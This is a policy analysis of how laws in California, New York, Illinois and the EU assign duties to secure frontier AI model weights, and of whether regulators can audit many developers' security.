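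Security can still give defenders a head start, and they can do a lot in six months. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached malicious users about five months later. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and finding a flaw is easier than fixing it everywhere. But the head start was possible only because nobody put the weights online in April. AISI similarly argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare.

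*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert's best guess was that efforts to repair the internet's software had sped up in response. The people doing that work were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

Defenders also need time to get repairs to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Delaying attackers' access to a new model is therefore most useful to organisations that can install updates quickly. Suppose defenders using a new frontier model need six months to find and fix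 flaws in the most important systems and install the updates, and a comparable open-weight model appears after six and a half months. If nobody steals the frontier model, defenders finish just in time. If someone steals it after one month, attackers have five months in which some of those systems are still exposed.

Delaying the spread of a new capability seems valuable in cybersecurity if defenders get early access to it and use it. Delay is probably less valuable against biological weapons, because new vaccines and protective equipment can take years to develop and distribute. But the possible harm is so large that even a short delay could justify strong security.

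The value of a delay also depends on who steals the model. A criminal group that can't train models would otherwise have to wait for an open-weight version, so theft saves it the whole wait. A state whose own developers are three months behind normally gains at most three months. A model that can automate AI research is an exception, because the state could use it to train better models and might never fall three months behind again. For such a model, the time until an open-weight version appears is a poor measure of the value of the developer's security.

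## Which developers should owe which security duties?

Security is most valuable at the developers that reach a dangerous capability first, and only until anyone can download an equivalent model. No legislature can name those developers in advance, so lawmakers have to identify them by something measurable. California, New York and Illinois use both the computing that went into a model and the company's revenue. The European Union (EU) starts from computing alone. A rule could also depend on what a model can do in tests, how close it is to the best models, or how much harm it could add beyond what downloadable models already make possible.

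### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a safety framework only from companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the same two tests as in New York. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is how the company will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

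Illinois applies these tests too, and its law's sentence about model weights is almost identical to New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as following one core template.

| Law | Who owes the security duty | What the developer must do | Start | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow its own practices for securing unreleased weights | January 2026 | No weights duty at or below $500 million |
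| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same, described "in detail" | 1 January 2027 | The same, plus an exemption for academic research at the state's universities |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same as California | 1 January 2028 | The same as California |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Simpler compliance for small firms, mainly in reporting |

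None of the three states sets a minimum level of protection. A developer that promises SL2 and delivers it complies, even if its model needs SL4. The phrase "in detail" in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* should at least make vague promises harder to defend. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, fairly describes them as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, since they prescribe little about security itself.

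In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the provision requiring a framework that covers model weights opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028". Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* dates the duty to safeguard weights from 1 January 2027, which is when other duties, such as reporting incidents and filing a disclosure statement, begin. The extra year makes little practical difference because the same companies will already owe the duty in California and New York.

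The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could mean the weights of models that aren't yet on sale, or any weights the developer hasn't published. The second reading is more sensible, since a model that customers use through a website is still worth stealing. It also fits the drafting better, because the laws define a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others, and a legislature that wanted to protect only models not yet on sale could have used that term.

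All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or causes another listed harm. If a foreign government copied a model without causing any of these harms, the developer might not have to tell anyone. A draft federal bill would not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

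European law is more demanding than the state laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it covers more models and more kinds of risk. Its requirement of "adequate" security is vague, but the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, makes it more concrete. A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a government, which makes the goal close to RAND's SL3. The goal must cover government attackers only if the developer expects them to attack. The Code also lists measures such as a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, and background checks on staff who could reach the weights. A developer may substitute another measure if it achieves the same objective.

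### Training compute

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and its instructions for doing so set out useful criteria for a threshold. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is harder for outsiders to verify now that leading developers publish so little about their training runs.

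LawAI, a legal research institute, commented on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the study that informed SB 53. LawAI agreed with the draft that, for now, compute thresholds combined with other measures are better than thresholds based on the developer. It also warned that any threshold will become obsolete, so legislators should make definitions quick and easy to update.

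Critics of compute thresholds usually object that compute is only loosely related to danger. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of state bills describes the worry that these thresholds burden developers behind the frontier while missing smaller models that reach concerning capabilities through more efficient training.

RAND has shown what a security regime built mostly on compute might look like. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven existing US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched several options for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Department of Commerce that registers models, assigns them to tiers, and approves each developer's security plan. The illustrative tiers are:

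| Training compute | What the developer would owe |
|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Protection against state attackers, with the government testing the defences |
| 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | Baseline controls and a yearly audit |
| Below 10^23 FLOP | Registration and self-certification |

The top tier starts at the same compute threshold as the state laws but is far more demanding. It specifies which attacker developers must defend against, and it has no revenue test, so a start-up would owe the same protection as Google. The middle tier spans a thousandfold range of compute, and at least 324 models had probably passed its lower bound of 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Most of them were far below the frontier, so yearly audits across this tier would use scarce expertise on models that hardly anyone would try to steal.

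Fixed tiers also change in meaning over time. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is 7 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025 and 81 by the end of 2028. If each developer had three to five, those 81 models would belong to 16 to 27 developers. But the forecast also includes only about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. By 2028, most models in RAND's top tier would therefore be well behind the leaders, but developers would still be expected to defend all of them against states.

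Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so some dangerous models would drop out of the top tier. For example, suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while the largest training run grows fivefold each year from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Date | Compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model from February 2025 | One tenth of the largest run |
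|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| February 2026 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| February 2027 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| February 2028 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^27 |

A regulator should lower the compute threshold by about two thirds each year to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, but raise it fivefold each year to keep pace with the leading developers. By early 2028 the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and 10^26 would be wrong for both purposes. The actual rates are uncertain, and the largest publicly known training run has barely grown since Grok 3, but the thresholds would diverge at any plausible rates. A legislature that plans to "update the threshold" therefore has to decide which danger it wants to address before deciding whether to raise or lower it.

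California has made it slow to update which developers its law covers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to do this by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. If the Legislature acted on them during 2027 and the change took effect the following January, the forecast number of models above 10^26 FLOP would have risen from 24 to 47 in the meantime. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's threshold itself.

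### Revenue and spending

The revenue test exists to spare small companies. SB 53's findings describe an aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million in revenue, and amendments raised it to $500 million.

New York's original financial test was based on training cost. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes that rule, which applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original test would have covered a start-up that spent investors' money on a huge model, but the amended one doesn't cover it until it has enough revenue. However, as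 computing gets cheaper, the cost of training a model of the same size eventually falls below $100 million, and a cost test no longer covers it.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of what a company can afford, but it has almost no connection to how much damage the company's model could do. Security duties based on revenue also start late. Suppose a start-up releases a frontier model in February 2027 and earns $2 billion by December. Because it had little revenue in 2026, California would not require it to protect the model's weights until January 2028. If open-weight models kept trailing by about 195 days, as they have recently, they would match the model's hacking ability by late August 2027. Most of the value of protecting the model from theft would be gone before the duty began.

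Spending is a better measure of a company's size for this purpose, because developers spend heavily before they earn. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal would base regulation mainly on the organisation rather than the model, with a trigger such as total annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing. This approach suits security particularly well because attackers break into companies, and a company's networks, buildings and staff protect all its models. Algorithmic insights also belong to an organisation and may not be tied to any one model.

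A spending trigger could catch a company like DeepSeek. The reported cost of V3's final training run would fall far below New York's original $100 million threshold, but analysts estimate that the company's total spending on servers is hundreds of times the cost of that run. The trigger would still treat a company with a large research budget and mediocre models like one at the frontier, so it works better for deciding which companies need a competent security programme than for deciding which models need protection against a state.

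### Tested capability

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the harm a thief could cause. Google's critical capability levels, Anthropic's thresholds, and the thresholds that SB 53 leaves large developers to choose all work this way. Under the EU Code, the security goal must reflect the model's current and expected capabilities, and the developer may add protections in stages as those capabilities grow.

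Security duties triggered by a model's capabilities can take effect too late. A partly trained model is worth stealing before anyone has finished testing it, and a developer can't build a shielded data centre in the weeks between a worrying test result and a release. A capability trigger therefore has to include a forecast of what the model in training will be able to do, and security has to be ready before the forecast comes true. Google's alert thresholds are a version of this, but they give months of warning at best, and the hardest protections take years to build.

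The developer usually runs the capability tests as well, and a worrying result costs it money. Even an honest developer has to decide how much help to a would-be weapon maker is too much, and Anthropic changed its wording on that point in 2026. Outsiders can read five developers' policies and debate the differences, but if fifty developers each used their own definition, the word "threshold" would become almost meaningless. A capability rule for many developers therefore needs common tests and common pass marks.

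Testing every model would also be wasteful. It would be sensible to use compute to decide which developers have to run the tests, and the results to decide how much security each developer owes. The compute threshold can then be low, because crossing it only requires a developer to test its model, not to build strong security. A low threshold would still miss some small models that turn out to be surprisingly dangerous, but fewer than 10^26 does.

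### Distance from the frontier

The EU AI Act uses both a relative test and a fixed compute threshold to identify models that pose systemic risk. Under the relative test, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to meet this test, and its developer can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. Read literally, the definition covers only models at least as capable as the best existing ones, so the threshold covers many more models than the definition does, and the gap grows every year.

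California's reviewers also have to consider distance from the frontier, because they must recommend definitions that fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

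A threshold at one tenth of the largest training run would keep the regulator's workload roughly constant, but it would also release developers from their duties for reasons unrelated to their own models. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, today's largest model will fall below the threshold after about 17 months, even though it will be as capable as it is now.

A relative threshold is safe only while capabilities spread quickly. Open-weight models have recently matched new hacking abilities in about six months, so 17 months of protection is more than enough for that danger. But if the best open-weight developers stopped publishing their models, old models could leave the system while their abilities were still scarce, and they would be less well guarded against theft than the newest ones.

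### Harm added to what is already available

A thief gains little from stealing a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The EU Code therefore exempts such models from its security commitment.

By the end of 2026, the exemption would leave well over half of the models above Europe's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP needing no protection against theft under the Code. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above the threshold by then, of which 45 already existed at the end of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best closed models, so it is almost certainly better overall than all 45, and the exemption would cover them.

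But a closed model could be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at most tasks and still be better at hacking, because Kimi was further behind in hacking than in general ability. The comparison should therefore cover each dangerous capability separately, and a developer should lose the exemption if its model is better than Kimi in even one.

The US states make a narrower comparison. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can point to a textbook, but it can't use another company's release as a reason not to assess its own. The drawback is that a large developer in California has to assess and manage risks from a model even if it adds nothing to what Kimi's users can already do.

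A rule based on added harm also makes every developer's duty depend on the least cautious publisher. Once somebody publishes a model with a dangerous ability, everyone else can stop guarding that ability. Further protection against theft would achieve nothing, so this is the right result for theft, even if it seems perverse. Developers would then have only the duty to prevent sabotage.

### Three difficult developers

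These measures mostly agree about OpenAI or Google, so the useful tests are awkward cases:

- A start-up that earned $50 million last year has trained one of the world's best models, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- An industrial company with $100 billion in revenue has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but anyone can download a better one.
- A small company has downloaded a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and has spent another 10^25 FLOP turning it into an exceptional hacker. It keeps the result to itself.

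The table adds a developer that publishes its weights.

| Measure | Start-up with a frontier model | Rich company with a lagging model | Company that modifies another's model | Developer that publishes its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Strong duty | Strong duty, though theft adds little harm | Usually no duty | Same duty before and after release, unless the rule has an exception |
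| Revenue | No duty | Strong duty | No duty while it is small | Depends on its income |
| Tested capability | Strong duty | Strong duty if the model is dangerous, even if better ones are free | Strong duty, if anyone runs the tests | Same duty before and after release, unless the rule has an exception |
| Distance from the frontier | Strong duty | Little or none | Depends on whether the rule measures performance or compute | Strong duty only if the model is near the frontier |
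| Harm added | Strong duty | None | Strong duty | Ends on release |

The start-up's duties would vary widely from one set of rules to another. In California it would have to publish a short report when it released the model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical incidents, but it would not have to protect the model's weights. Under RAND's tiers it would need security that could withstand attacks by a state. In Europe it would have to provide adequate security regardless of its revenue.

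The industrial company has the opposite problem under the state laws and RAND's tiers, though the EU Code handles its case correctly. The state laws require it to write a full framework, and RAND's tiers would require it to defend its model against nation-states, even though none would want the model. The company can afford the expense, but its security staff would be more useful almost anywhere else.

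Current law is weakest on modified models. California, New York and Illinois all count the compute a developer uses to modify an earlier model. But the California and New York laws apply only to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The small company has used a tenth of that, so it isn't a frontier developer under those laws. The Illinois law leaves out those words and refers to anyone who trains a frontier model with compute that meets the definition. That definition includes "the original training run", so a court might count the first developer's compute too. If it did, a company could become a frontier developer by making a trivial change to a very large model.

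European guidance generally treats a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than the company used. Yet small teams can add the most ability per dollar through additional training. Capability tests would identify this model, but only if someone knew it existed. One practical rule would require any company that does specialised training on a model already known to be near the frontier to test for the abilities it set out to improve. The original developer can't enforce this once the weights are public, so the duty would have to fall on whoever modifies the model.

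### Developers that publish their weights

A duty to prevent theft has some use even for a company that plans to give its model away, because the weights need protection before release. A thief who takes them a month early gets a month's head start on everyone else, including the people who could use that month to repair software. The developer may also remove a dangerous ability before release, or decide after testing not to publish at all, and in both cases it needs to guard the unpublished version. Tampering is a bigger concern than it is for a closed model, because everyone who downloads the model receives the altered copy.

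If a model is certain to be released openly soon, the required level of protection could reasonably be lower than for a closed model of the same ability. It shouldn't be lower merely because the developer usually publishes its models. A developer that keeps a stronger version for its own use should give that version full protection.

Once a model's weights are public, they no longer need protection from theft. The state laws therefore protect only "unreleased" weights, and the EU Code ends its security commitment for a model once anyone can download it. The developer still has a duty to keep the official copy genuine, for example by signing it cryptographically so that users can detect a doctored version. It must also continue to protect its unreleased models and its training methods.

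Publishing a model's weights gives everyone what a thief would have taken, so the decision to publish deserves at least as much scrutiny as the security measures. A rule that required developers to protect a model against states, then allowed them to publish it soon afterward, would make sense only if something had changed in between, such as a test showing that the model was less dangerous than expected. California requires large developers to describe how they review their risk assessments before deploying a model, including by publishing it, but they don't need the state's approval to go ahead.

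Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the Trump administration's new voluntary review of frontier models exempts open-weight models made by US companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell why. The exemption makes little sense if the review is meant to check whether new models are safe, because publishing the weights is the one kind of release a developer can't reverse. It would be reasonable if the review covered only defences against theft. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind the closed frontier in December, which limits the damage for now, but the exemption will be much harder to defend if American developers close that gap.

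### Should a small firm owe less?

Mitch and colleagues define proportionality as fitting requirements to an organisation's level of risk and its capacity to comply. For most companies these go together, since a large company usually has more to lose and more money to protect it. They conflict for a small company with a frontier model, and the definition doesn't settle which should take priority.

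New York's legislators heard a version of this argument in 2025. PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta opposed the RAISE Act, arguing that it would place unworkable burdens on small developers. The bill's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it would apply only to the largest companies, those spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. Exempting small firms answered the objection, so neither side had to say what a small firm with a dangerous model should owe. California's legislators, by contrast, acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

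Much of the cost of security is fixed, which is the main argument for letting small firms do less. If a given level of security costs $20 million a year, that is 40 per cent of revenue for a firm earning $50 million and 0.04 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could create barriers for small firms and limit innovation. They also think that firms are more likely to comply with proportionate rules. Firms that can't meet a duty do tend to produce paperwork rather than improve their security.

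However, the damage from a stolen model doesn't depend on the size of the company that lost it. Suppose the same $20 million halves the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If a theft would do $1 billion of damage to the public, the spending prevents $50 million of expected damage a year and is worthwhile. If a theft would do $100 million of damage, the spending prevents only $5 million a year and is not worthwhile. The developer's revenue matters only if the cost would close the company, in which case society also loses whatever the company would have produced.

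Once a model is dangerous enough, the case for requiring the same protection from every developer is stronger than the case for scaling it to the developer's size. A lower standard for small firms would give thieves easier targets, and each additional small firm with a frontier model would add another. For paperwork, frequent audits, and models that add little harm, there is a strong case for asking less of small firms.

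Governments can give small firms relief without lowering the standard. They can subsidise the firms' security, accept a shorter report, or let them meet the standard by renting computers from a company that already meets it. The EU's simplified reporting is one example, whereas the American revenue test removes the duty to protect the weights altogether. Governments can also give firms extra time, but it has to come before the model exists. Illinois gives a company 90 days after it becomes a large frontier developer before its first audit requirement begins. That delay is harmless for an audit, but a similar grace period for protecting weights would lift the duty during some of the months when the model is most worth stealing.

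## Can regulators check the security of many developers?

Holding small developers to the same standard as large ones works only if someone can tell whether they meet it. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because a careful company and a careless one can publish much the same policy. A regulator could get to know the buildings, networks and security staff of five developers, but with fifty it would have to choose which ones to examine closely.

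### Methods for a few firms and for thousands

Few industries are supervised as closely as US nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. Operators must also report events that could compromise security, and the NRC carries out extra inspections at plants with repeated or serious problems. Nobody can run a reactor without a licence, so operators take the threat of losing one seriously.

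Few regulators can afford resident inspectors at hundreds of firms, so they use cheaper methods as the number of firms grows. The boundaries in this table are rough, and most regulators mix the methods.

| Firms to check | Typical method | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A handful | Inspectors based at each firm, following a plan made for it | Problems that inspectors excuse because they have grown close to the firm |
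| Dozens | A scheduled audit of every firm | Changes between audits |
| Hundreds | A short review of every firm and full audits of a sample | Most of the weak firms in any given year |
| Thousands or more | Automated scans and self-certification | Whatever a scanner can't see, and wrong answers |

A scan can reveal that a server lacks an important update, but not whether two people really have to approve access to the model weights or whether an engineer has taken a bribe. The cheap methods therefore work reasonably well for checking the basic measures of SL1 and SL2, but poorly for checking defences against insiders and states.

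### Inspectors for 5, 20 and 50 developers

The staff a regulator needs depends on how long each check takes. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an inspector works 44 weeks a year, and every developer takes the same effort to inspect:

- A full audit occupies four inspectors for 11 weeks, or one person-year.
- Close oversight means four resident inspectors and one full audit a year, or five person-years per developer.
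- Sampling means a short review of every developer each year, taking a tenth of a person-year, and a full audit of one developer in five. That averages 0.3 person-years per developer.

| Inspectors needed | 5 developers | 20 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close oversight of all | 25 | 100 | 250 |
| Annual audit of all | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Sampling | 1.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Close oversight of up to ten, sampling for the rest | 25 | 53 | 62 |

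The last row is the most encouraging, because forecasts suggest that the number of developers near the frontier will stay fairly stable, possibly below ten, even as many more pass any fixed compute threshold. If that is right, the most expensive kind of oversight doesn't have to grow with the industry. But the regulator still has to pick the right developers, and it might overlook a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

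Annual audits can miss the period when protection matters most, which is the 195 days or so before open-weight models match a new hacking ability. If audit dates are unrelated to release dates, an annual audit has a 53 per cent chance of falling within that period. With one-in-five sampling, the chance is 11 per cent. A later audit may uncover poor security only after the model is no longer worth stealing. Regulators would do better to schedule audits around training runs, so that inspectors arrive before a dangerous model is finished.

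Sampling can also miss the worst firms, which matters because a thief needs only one weak developer. If 5 of 50 developers have poor security and the regulator audits 10 at random, there is a 31 per cent chance that it audits none of the 5. Sampling is still a good way to estimate the industry's average security.

### RAND's study of other industries

RAND's 2025 study by Mitch and colleagues is the most direct attempt to learn from industries that already have security checks. It compares what it counts as seven US security regimes, although its overview lists eight: nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services, and two for government contractors. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, but relatively few were current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant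 to take part during the change of administration.

The study identifies four elements that every regime needs:

- The body in charge must have legal authority, expertise and enough staff.
- Its security requirements must make clear what firms have to protect and how well.
- It must have a way to verify compliance, such as audits, scans or incident reports.
- It must be able to enforce the rules, through fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity.

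Regimes that were weak in any of these had more trouble getting firms to comply. But Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which approach produces the best security, so their cases are more useful for showing how checks fail than for proving which ones work.

The way a regulator writes its requirements affects how many firms it can check. A prescriptive rule specifies exactly what a firm must do, such as which kind of encryption to use, so an inspector can verify compliance quickly. An outcome-based rule sets a goal, such as keeping intruders away from the model weights, and lets the firm choose the means. The regulator then has to judge whether each firm's plan is good enough, which takes more time and skill. Researchers have found that judging these plans is difficult to scale, and that firms without their own security teams struggle to write them.

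Prescriptive rules have a drawback too, because firms may complete the checklist and stop thinking about security. AI doesn't yet have a good checklist, since experts disagree about what SL4 and SL5 require. The first inspectors would therefore have to judge individual plans, which is the kind of work that is hardest to scale as the number of developers grows.

### Where checks have failed

The US law on patient privacy, HIPAA, covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations, far too many for its regulator, the Department of Health and Human Services, to visit. In the law's early years, the department relied mostly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Between 2010 and 2023, its investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent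 while complaints and incidents increased. At one point it had 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000 organisations.

Frontier developers will never be that numerous, so defence contractors are a closer comparison. They handle sensitive military information and depend on a customer that cares about security. The Department of Defense at first let them attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. Some had no multifactor authentication. Many contractors must now pass an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

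This case is a reason to be wary of relying on AI developers' published policies. Self-attestation failed even though the contractors had specific rules, written by a paying customer whose business they could lose. Frontier developers have better security teams than many small contractors, but their rules are vaguer and they face much more capable attackers.

Outside assessment can miss flaws and cause delays. The payment card industry requires automated scans, but independent tests found that some scanners missed known flaws, so seriously insecure companies received certificates. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, had too little capacity for the growing number of applicants, and some agencies stopped waiting and used services without approval. A licensing system for AI models could face similar pressure if a backlog delayed releases by months.

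A tailored regime can also become outdated or lapse. Under the US programme for high-risk chemical facilities, government auditors helped each site write a security plan that met 18 general standards. This let a university laboratory and a large factory protect their chemicals in different ways. But a 2020 review found that the government had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce the rules.

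High-containment laboratories, which handle dangerous pathogens, resemble frontier developers in that an accident at one could harm people everywhere. In 2007, as these laboratories were multiplying, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, told a congressional committee that no federal agency knew how many there were or was responsible for assessing their combined risk. Experts had told the GAO that every laboratory carries some baseline risk, so the total rises with the number of laboratories, and that new ones with less experience are more dangerous. In 2009 the GAO recommended making a single body responsible for evaluating the expansion as a whole.

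The experts were giving their judgment, not a measured accident rate, but a simple calculation supports them. An inspector could reasonably pass each of fifty AI developers as having only a 5 per cent chance of losing a model to theft in a year, yet the chance of at least one theft among them that year would be 92 per cent. Someone has to be responsible for this combined risk, and an ordinary inspection regime doesn't assign that responsibility to anyone.

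### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues turned these lessons into three possible compliance regimes for AI, along with a fourth option that avoids formal requirements.

| Option | Who it covers | How anyone would check | Likely security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer above a risk threshold | Inspections, government penetration tests, quarterly reports | High | Heavy |
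| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Accredited outside assessors, regular scans, periodic renewal | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside audits and a public register | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody is obliged to take part | No common check | Low | Light |

Only the first option covers a developer that does not want to take part. Agencies such as the National Security Agency, which already has teams that imitate foreign attackers, would run penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. The main drawback of this option is its cost.

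Federal buying power would probably influence today's leading developers, since agencies already use their models. It would have less effect on a start-up that sells only to businesses, or on a foreign company. Industry certification would draw on the people who understand the technology best, and firms might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But an industry body has to keep its standards low enough that members don't leave. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies didn't fully comply until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. An AI consortium would probably work better with five members than with fifty, because a small group would watch one another more closely.

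The fines in RAND's first option also work less well for small firms. A developer that failed an inspection would first get a corrective plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure. If it didn't comply, fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with further daily penalties. But the researchers suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. For a start-up earning $50 million a year, the cap would be $1 million.

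If adequate security costs $20 million a year and a developer without it is certain to be caught, a fine has to exceed $20 million to make compliance worthwhile. The 2 per cent cap allows a fine that large only if the company's revenue exceeds $1 billion. If the regulator audits only one developer in five, the fine has to exceed $100 million, and revenue has to exceed $5 billion. A regulator of small frontier developers would therefore need another power in RAND's plan, to halt training or deployment until the company fixes the problem.

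### Who can check AI developers today

Several public bodies now have some role in overseeing frontier developers, but few can inspect their security.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit for checking security |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Writes guidance and evaluates models with developers' agreement | No power to compel an inspection |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models and researches safeguards; it had over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Depends on voluntary access |
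| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue | Its staff, more than 125 in 2025, cover the whole AI Act |
| California's emergency services office and Attorney General | The office receives incident reports and risk assessments; the Attorney General can sue | No routine inspections |

CAISI and AISI are good at testing whether a model can hack a network, which helps determine how much protection the model needs. Checking whether a company provides that protection takes different expertise, in locks, staff vetting, chips and internal networks.

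California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But the law created no dedicated regulator, and Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes its functions as dispersed. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

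ARI's complaint is fair on security. Journalists and whistleblowers can expose a false statement about a model's behaviour, but a poorly protected server usually goes unnoticed until somebody breaks into it. Carnegie's November 2026 report on SB 53 is more favourable. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a first step that leaves companies to design their own protections and lets public bodies verify their claims. They also conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating developers and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

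California has started to build a system for checking AI developers. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Two months later, the state published recommendations for a much stronger system, in which it would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to act on the recommendations quickly after taking office in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

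The governor's announcement describes standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would include thousands of firms that only build products on somebody else's model. California could hold them all to a few basic rules, but if it promised independent testing for each, it would soon have the same problem as the health department.

Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. If each audit took one person-year, auditing the five or so companies that clearly qualify today would be easy. But 16 to 27 developers might have passed the law's compute threshold by the end of 2028, so the state may need several capable audit firms within a year of the audits starting, unless the law's revenue test excludes many of those developers. The auditors will also have no minimum level of security to enforce.

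### Are there enough auditors?

The federal government is asking for auditors even sooner. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The six are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies have until January, after the deadline for hiring auditors, to agree on standards for their controls, so the first auditors may have little to measure against.

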